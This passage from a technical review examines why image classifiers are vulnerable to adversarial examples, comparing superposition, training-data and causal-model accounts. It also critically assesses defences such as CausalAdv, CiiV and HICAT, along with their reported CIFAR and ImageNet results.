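They described each successful attack with two lists of values, one value per class, excluding the original and target classes. The first list estimates how much the perturbation changes each class's logit, using the gradient at the clean image. The second uses only the final layer's weights and gives the overlap of each class vector with $w_t-w_s$. In one attack that changed the prediction from truck to car, the perturbation also raised the "ship" logit and lowered the "horse" logit, as the overlaps predicted. The table gives the average correlation between the two lists at a perturbation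 budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend, with a drop from 0.80 to 0.33. Its clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, so lower accuracy in the narrow networks doesn't explain the trend.

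A fair share of the decline follows from geometry, however. Any successful attack has to move the bottleneck activations somewhat towards the target class, and in two dimensions there are few ways to do that. If the ten class vectors were evenly spread and the movement were otherwise random, the lists would have an average correlation of about 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.38 in five, counting all ten classes. The observed values of 0.89 and 0.59 are higher, so the attacks do follow the overlaps.

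The researchers manipulated the bottleneck here, but the correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. Their figures for accuracy on CIFAR-10 give a different picture:

| Dimensions per class | Clean images | Attacked at 2/255 | Blur, noise and other common damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
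| 1.0 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues use this comparison to argue that low capacity alone doesn't explain vulnerability, because widening the bottleneck raises accuracy on damaged images but barely changes accuracy under attack. But the same results are also evidence against overlap in the final layer as the main cause. Widening the bottleneck reduced the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, yet attacks remained almost as effective. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly afterward fell from 20% to 15%. In the argmax task, by contrast, the equivalent change removed all adversarial examples.

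Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, since the bottleneck controls only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images is evidence that superposition is not necessary. Two classes and one relevant feature should require little superposition, but a ResNet18 trained on these images was still easy to attack.

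Overlap may arise without a deliberate bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. As before, the outcome measured was the form of the attacks.

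### Making networks robust and measuring superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active together, such a network stores more of them in superposition. Across 30 networks trained on data of varying sparsity, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs.

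Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used in the attack. Gorton and Lewis think this would hide part of the effect rather than create it, because fewer active features should make a network harder to attack. They also ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training to make networks more robust while keeping the data's sparsity the same. This reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the networks they compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition predicted, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation.

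Gorton and Lewis's evidence from photographs is indirect, because nobody can yet set the level of superposition throughout a large network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, on ResNet18 networks with different degrees of robustness. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but the robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however the features overlap.

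They also found that PGD raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The superposition account predicts this kind of increase. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also activate more features on any unfamiliar input, so random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

### Do the two accounts compete?

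The data account concerns which patterns predict the label, while the representation account concerns how a network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues present their representation account as complementary to the data account. They argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those of other features. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment in a similar way, suggesting that a new network learns from the perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features.

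The four-class network with two dimensions shows how far this reading applies. Suppose a researcher attacks it towards random target classes and relabels the inputs with those targets. An attack towards class 2 changes the inputs, averaged over the original classes, in the direction $(0,1,0,-1)$. A new network that weights each input by its correlation with the label would compute the score for class 2 as input 2 minus input 4, exactly as the old network does, and would classify most ordinary inputs correctly. The data contain no fragile feature in Nakkiran's sense, because the evidence for each class defines the correct label. The new network learns partly from leakage, as in Goh's experiment, and partly from the old network's interference.

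If the target were the next class instead, an input of class 1 would still have 0.75 of its own evidence after the attack, against 0.25 for class 2, so the new network would learn to label class 1 inputs as "2". The CIFAR-10 networks mostly did not learn this shift. Their training images must have contained patterns that a small perturbation could overwrite and that the new networks relied on more than the visible content. Superposition in this small example doesn't produce such patterns, so the next-class result remains the best evidence for the data account.

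Attacking a network that had no superposition in any layer but was trained on ordinary photographs would help distinguish the two accounts. Attacks should still succeed if fragile patterns in the data are enough to cause vulnerability, but mostly fail if superposition is the primary cause. No one can yet build such a network, but the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues allows a partial test. A researcher could train one network on it and another on the original images, then compare their levels of superposition. A gain in robustness with no drop in superposition would support the data account. A gain with a drop would fit both accounts, because a dataset with fewer useful patterns also gives a network less to store.

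## Causal models of image data and the defences built on them

The experiments on training data show that classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but are easily disrupted. Some researchers explain these patterns with a causal model of how photographs and labels arise. In their view, classifiers are vulnerable because they use features that correlate with the label but are not part of the object, such as the grass around a cow or a faint texture in the background. An attack can then change those features without changing the object. Defences built on this hypothesis also test it, because if it is right, removing the supposed cause should make a network more robust.

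### Two graphs for the same photographs

A causal graph joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, start with content $C$, which makes a cat a cat, and style $S$, which covers everything else. Together these produce the image $X$, but only content determines the label $Y$. The attacker computes a perturbation $E$ from the image, the label and the network's weights $\theta$. Adding $E$ to $X$ gives the image $\tilde X$ that the network receives:

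$$C\to Y,\qquad C\to X\leftarrow S,\qquad (X,Y,\theta)\to E,\qquad X\to\tilde X\leftarrow E .$$

Setting the perturbation $E$ to zero, written $do(E=0)$, gives ordinary photographs. An attack replaces the rule that produces $E$. A new rule that doesn't use the classifier's weights gives a black-box attack, and one that doesn't use the image gives a single perturbation meant to work on many images.

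Content and style are independent in this graph, so style alone gives no information about the label. They become related once the image is known. Suppose one pixel has the value $x_1=c+s$, where $c$ is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and $s$ is 1 in bright light and 0 in dim light. If $x_1=1$, the photograph shows either a cat in dim light or a dog in bright light, so knowing the light determines the label. Zhang and colleagues call this relation a spurious correlation and conclude that networks are vulnerable because they focus on it.

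The same example casts doubt on that conclusion. If a second pixel records only the light, $x_2=s$, a perfect classifier computes $x_1-x_2$. An attacker can exploit its use of $x_2$, but using style is not a mistake here, because a classifier that ignored this pixel would get a quarter of the images wrong if all four combinations were equally common.

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, draw a different graph for their method, CiiV. It contains a confounder $C$, a hidden common cause such as a local texture or faint shadow, which affects both the image and $Y$. A fourth variable $R$, a mask that the researcher places over the image, affects only the image:

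$$X\leftarrow C\to Y,\qquad X\to Y,\qquad R\to X .$$

The CiiV graph can represent the correlation between cows and grass, but the CausalAdv graph cannot, because its style variable is independent of content. Xiao and colleagues found that networks can often identify the class from the background alone, which favours the CiiV graph for backgrounds. For fainter patterns, images alone are not enough to decide between the graphs, because nobody has labelled which parts of a pixel's value come from content, style or a confounder.

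In the CiiV graph, Tang and colleagues define $Y$ as the prediction, but the network's only input is the image, so a confounder $C$ can affect the prediction only through the image. The arrow from $C$ to $Y$ makes sense only if $Y$ is the label in the training data, from which the network may learn the association. They also assume that a small perturbation leaves the image's causal effect unchanged, and treat any resulting change in the output as confounding. Every adversarial error then counts as confounding by definition, even in Nakkiran's network for black and white images, whose training data contained no fragile feature.

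### CausalAdv as a test

To locate the cause, Zhang and colleagues split the probability of a label into parts for each possible style $s$:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s).$$

They argue that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so an attack must work by changing the second factor. However, the equation also holds with any other variable in place of style, so it does not show that style in particular is the cause.

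Their defence adds a second classifier, $g$, which receives only an estimate of the style. With $h$ as the main classifier and $L$ as the cross-entropy loss, training minimises

$$L(h(\tilde X),Y)+\gamma L(h(X),Y)+\lambda\big[L(g(\tilde X),Y)+\beta L(g(X),Y)\big].$$

The constants set the weight of each part. When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are zero, this is ordinary adversarial training. Style has no labels, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the directions in the network's internal representation that are uncorrelated with those the final layer uses. If the representation follows a Gaussian distribution, this estimate is also independent of the logits. But "style" then means something the classifier does not use for its answer, which fits poorly with the claim that classifiers rely too much on style.

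The extra term trains $g$ to predict the label from style on both clean and attacked images. This makes the association between style and label more stable and probably stronger, rather than removing it, so a gain in robustness isn't evidence of what happens when a network stops relying on style.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that encourages similar predictions for clean and attacked images. The first three columns are for a ResNet-18, and the last is for the larger WRN-34-10.

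| Training | Clean, best version | PGD, best version | PGD, end of training | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 46.38% | 49.58% |
| With the style term | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.82% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.80% | 52.46% |
| TRADES with the style term | 81.22% | 54.55% | 53.64% | 54.09% |

The gain under AutoAttack is about 2 points. The gain at the end of ordinary adversarial training is larger, partly because the style term reduces robust overfitting, a drop in accuracy on attacked test images late in training. Many kinds of extra training signal might do the same. Giving $g$ a random part of the representation would show whether the choice of "style" matters, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this control.

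Increasing the style term's weight, $\lambda$, did not consistently improve robustness, which suggests that the term may not address the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 53.28% to 54.44%, but raising it to 2 reduced accuracy to 53.16%. On CIFAR-100, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 2 increased accuracy under PGD by 1.2 points but reduced accuracy on clean images by 6.3 points.

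### Hidden gradients

A defence can look strong because it hides the gradient that an attack uses. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But pushing many pixels across a rounding boundary may change the label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, then test the resulting image on the full system.

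Researchers suspect hidden gradients when a single-step attack does more damage than a repeated one, when perturbations made on another network work better than those made with the tested network's own gradients, or when accuracy stays high even though the attacker can change the image without limit.

CausalAdv passes the checks that Zhang and colleagues report. At the end of training, their ResNet-18 was 59.17% accurate under the fast gradient sign method and 51.82% under 20 steps of PGD, but 83.65% under a black-box version of PGD. They also tested an attacker who knew the defence by adding its training loss to PGD's objective, which reduced accuracy only to 51.68%.

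That attack was a weak test because $g$ plays no part in the network's final answer, so an attacker gains little by targeting it. Ordinary PGD run for 100 steps reduced accuracy further, to 48.05%. The AutoAttack results are better evidence. After training, CausalAdv leaves an ordinary network with no random steps or rounding, so its small gain is probably real.

### Estimating a causal effect with random masks

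Tang and colleagues want to estimate $P(y\mid do(x))$, the probability of a label when someone sets the image to $x$. If the confounder were visible, they could average over its values:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c).$$

Because it is hidden, they use an instrumental variable, which changes $x$ but is independent of the confounder and affects $y$ only through $x$. In a linear model, the confounder's contribution cancels when the researcher compares two values of the instrument for the same image:

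$$w_{xy}=\frac{y_{r_1}-y_{r_2}}{x_{r_1}-x_{r_2}} .$$

For example, let $y=2x+3c$, so the true effect of $x$ on $y$ is 2. If $x$ is the sum of $c$ and an independent term with the same variance, a straight-line fit over many images gives a slope of 3.5. But for a single image, where $c$ is fixed at 1, an instrument that moves $x$ from 1 to 3 moves $y$ from 5 to 9, and dividing the change in $y$ by the change in $x$ gives the correct effect of 2.

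The instrument in CiiV imitates the retina, which sees most sharply near the centre of gaze:

1. Choose nine points in the image as centres of gaze.
2. For each, draw a random mask that keeps more pixels near the centre than far away.
3. Shift the brightness by a random amount between −0.9 and 0.9, and set negative values to zero. Do this three times, average the results and apply the mask.
4. Train the network to classify the masked images, with a penalty on pairs of masks.

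For masks that cover shares $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ of the image and produce outputs $Y_i$ and $Y_j$, the penalty is

$$\big\|\alpha_jY_i-\alpha_iY_j\big\| .$$

It rests on the assumption that $Y_i=\alpha_iY^*+k$, where $Y^*$ is the causal effect of the whole image and $k$ is the confounder's fixed contribution. Under this assumption, the penalty equals $|\alpha_j-\alpha_i|\,\|k\|$, which is zero when two masks cover equal shares ($\alpha_i=\alpha_j$), however large $k$ is. Four of the nine centres lie symmetrically near the corners, so pairs of their masks cover nearly equal shares and barely penalize the confounder's contribution.

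No one can check from images alone whether evidence from the object grows in proportion to coverage while fragile patterns behave differently. A faint texture spread evenly over the image would also grow with coverage, so CiiV would treat it as causal. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume fragile patterns are local and collapse under different masks.

Their most direct test uses images with a planted confounder. Each image shows a triangle, square or circle and some small coloured blocks, and each block has an 80% chance of taking the colour associated with that shape. An attack on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, while an attack on the CiiV network altered the shapes. The result is easy to interpret because the researchers know the cause. But the evidence consists of example images, and the attack had a budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget.

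### How much of the gain is randomness?

Tang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare CiiV with adversarial training and with randomised smoothing, which classifies several noisy copies of an image. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm.

| Training | Clean | PGD, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.42% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
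| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.94% | 47.19% | 43.18% | 55.46% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44% | 47.06% | 40.10% | 75.02% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 50.75% | 43.23% | 82.48% |

CiiV matches adversarial training under L-infinity without training on attacks. Its L2 loss of only 4.4 points is suspiciously small, since the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues lost about 20 at the same budget. The two methods that add randomness have the highest L2 scores in the table.

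Randomness can weaken an attack without making the classifier more robust. Suppose the network draws a new random mask on each run, and each mask keeps 300 of 1,000 equally important pixels. A single-step attack that uses one mask changes only the 300 pixels it keeps, and the next mask keeps about 90 of those. An attacker who averages the gradient over many masks would change all 1,000 pixels, so any mask would keep 300 changed pixels.

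Tang and colleagues cite AutoAttack as evidence that CiiV is robust to attackers who adapt to it, but they do not describe an attack that averages over the random masks and brightness shifts. Their other checks include attacks with no practical limit on the perturbation, which reduced accuracy to zero, and PGD with more steps, which stopped making progress after about 100 steps. These results rule out a complete loss of the gradient, but not a noisy gradient that makes the attack less efficient.

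The results depend strongly on how many brightness shifts are averaged. With one shift, which leaves the most noise, accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack was 57.25%. It fell to 43.23% with three shifts and 37.87% with five, while clean accuracy rose from 82.44% to 88.29%. Noise might improve accuracy under attack by destroying fragile patterns or by misleading the attack. Using the same random draws in every run and revealing them to the attacker would help distinguish these explanations.

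Removing the causal penalty also tests whether it is responsible for the gain in robustness. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack was 0% for the ordinary network, 18.32% with the random masks and brightness shifts alone, and 23.05% with the penalty added. About four-fifths of the measured gain therefore remained without the penalty, though Tang and colleagues regard the masks alone as an approximate form of the same method.

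### Backgrounds that help and backgrounds that mislead

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies reliance on backgrounds more directly. It begins with inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered within the perturbation budget to make the network more confident in the correct class, using the gradient to lower the loss rather than raise it. An earlier method, UIAT, trains a network so that its predictions for attacked images resemble its predictions for these high-confidence images.

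Luo and colleagues measured how much the area highlighted by Grad-CAM overlapped the background on a small subset of ImageNet. The overlap grew with the strength of the inverse perturbation, and grew more for the network trained with UIAT than for one with standard adversarial training. They conclude that the extra confidence comes from the background. But Grad-CAM is correlation-based, so it might highlight the background even if changes to the object produce most of the added confidence. Restoring the inverse example's background to its clean values would show how much of the gain came from the background.

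They did intervene in another experiment, using a segmentation program to outline the objects in 50 photographs from each ImageNet class and then removing the backgrounds. Accuracy fell substantially for some classes, changed little for others and rose for a few. A network that recognises a snowplough partly from snow may therefore lose useful evidence when a defence suppresses all context.

Chance could account for some of the spread between classes. If removing the background had no average effect but changed the result for 20% of the images, half for the better and half for the worse, the measured change for a class of 50 images would typically vary by about 6 points. Among 1,000 classes, the largest changes would be about 20 points in each direction. Repeating the test on new photographs from the classes with the largest gains and losses would show which differences persist. The fill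 that replaces the background can also reduce accuracy, as it can whenever a researcher removes part of an image.

Their own method, HICAT, tries to decide for each image how much of the background's influence to remove. It compares the probability of the correct class on the whole image, $p$, with the probability after noise replaces the object, $p'$. The score is

$$b=\frac{[p-p']_+-[p'-p]_+}{[p-p']_++[p'-p]_++\xi},$$

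where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A small network learns to predict this score, and the prediction $\hat b$ adjusts the logits $z$ of the inverse example using the logits $z_B$ of its background alone:

$$z^*=z-\frac{1-\hat b}{2}\,z_B .$$

The method changes nothing if the score is 1 and subtracts the background's logits completely if it is −1. Training then pulls the predictions for attacked images towards those given by $z^*$. A further term pushes the logits of the inverse example away from the direction of the background's logits.

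The score does not measure what Luo and colleagues want it to. Only one of the two differences can be above zero, so $b$ is close to 1 whenever removing the object lowers the probability, even slightly. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 for a whole photograph, 0.05 for the background alone and 0.9 for the object alone. The background lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, but the score is almost 1, which Luo and colleagues interpret as "supportive or neutral". To measure the background's contribution, they would have to remove the background instead of the object.

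The method still improved on the baselines when all methods used the same network design and training schedule. DHAT, the group's earlier method, always subtracts the background's logits in full. The table gives accuracies for WRN-28-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | AutoAttack | ImageNet: clean | AutoAttack |
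|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 57.65% | 29.03% | 62.64% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 59.14% | 30.17% | 65.90% | 41.70% |
| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 62.38% | 31.24% | 67.12% | 42.85% |

The masks and scores affect only training, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain these results. On CIFAR-10, subtracting half of the background's logits for every image gave 52.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as DHAT's full subtraction. Using one weight per class raised this to 53.73%, and using one per image, as HICAT does, raised it to 54.56%. Adjusting the subtraction by class or image therefore seems to help, but the reason is unclear because of the problem with the score. Shuffling the scores among the images would test whether the match between score and image matters.

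Replacing Grad-CAM's masks with more accurate ones from a segmentation model trained on a large separate dataset also raised accuracy under AutoAttack, from 54.56% to 56.10%. This supports the idea that separating object from background improves robustness, although Luo and colleagues did not test random masks of equal area.

Even so, the network's accuracy falls by more than 31 percentage points under attack, from 85.92% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The correction removes at most part of the background's influence, so backgrounds could still contribute to the remaining vulnerability. But these gains are weak evidence that background correlations are the main cause.

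### Choosing what to attack from a causal graph

A causal graph can also guide an attack. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, object that most attacks change features without considering what else would change as a result. Someone who alters an applicant's income in a loan application, for example, should also alter the ratio of debt to income. Their method, CADE, is easiest to follow in a linear example, here with every coefficient set to 1:

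$$y=x_1+u_y,\qquad x_2=x_3+y+u_2 .$$

The variable $x_1$ is a cause of the target $y$, $x_2$ is an effect of $y$, and $x_3$ is another cause of $x_2$. The terms $u_y$ and $u_2$ are independent noise with equal variance. The most accurate linear prediction is

$$\hat y=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3 .$$

It uses $x_3$ to subtract that variable's share of $x_2$. None of the following changes affects $y$, but two of them affect the prediction:

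| Change | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Raise $x_2$ by 1 | +0.5 |
| Raise $x_3$ by 1 and let $x_2$ rise with it | 0 |
| Raise $x_3$ by 1 and hold $x_2$ fixed | −0.5 |

An ordinary attack may use the last option, which breaks the relation between $x_3$ and $x_2$. CADE allows only changes whose consequences follow the graph, so here it would target $x_2$. It generates an example in three steps:

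1. **Abduction.** Work out the noise terms from the original example. If $x_1=1$, $y=1$, $x_3=2$ and $x_2=4$, then $u_2=1$.
2. **Action.** Set the chosen variable to a new value, such as $x_2=5$.
3. **Prediction.** Keep the other noise terms and recompute everything that the chosen variable affects. Here, nothing depends on $x_2$, so the other values stay the same.

For photographs, Cai and colleagues apply the same steps to hidden variables such as the object and the background, and a generative model produces the new image. They avoid changing the label or its causes. In one example, they place a car in outer space, and a network labels it a satellite. Like the background swaps of Xiao and colleagues, this shows reliance on context, not sensitivity to small perturbations. The result also depends on having the right graph, which researchers must assume or learn from data when working with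 photographs.

### Would modelling the causal direction help?

Cai and colleagues call a model that uses only $x_1$ the most robust, because it ignores everything except the causes of $y$. In the example, however, its average squared error is twice the full model's. No such model can be built for photographs, because the pixels are effects of the object and none of them causes its class.

Schölkopf and colleagues suggest a different approach in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They argue that adversarial examples should be harder to find for a predictor that approximates a causal mechanism, because such mechanisms tend to stay the same when other conditions change. With photographs, the mechanism runs from object to pixels, the reverse of what an ordinary classifier learns. A generative classifier models how each class produces images and then applies Bayes' rule:

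$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

A generative classifier chooses the class that best accounts for the whole image, weighting each class by how common it is. This could help against adversarial attacks if ordinary networks fail because they rely on a few convenient cues and ignore the rest.

But modelling images in the causal direction does not guarantee robustness. Suppose the 3,072 pixel values of cat photographs are on average 0.02 brighter than those of dog photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A generative classifier that uses these exact distributions will almost never be wrong, because the noise in an image's average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.0018. Yet darkening every value by 0.01, about a third of the usual perturbation budget, moves a typical cat photograph to the decision boundary. An ordinary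 linear classifier would learn the same rule from enough data.

A generative classifier is therefore more likely to help when the weakness comes from how a network fits the data than when the data themselves contain a fragile pattern. Some generative classifiers also sample at random or run a search for every image, which makes their robustness harder to test. Unless an attack averages over that randomness or follows the gradient through the search, the classifier could look robust for the same reason CiiV might.
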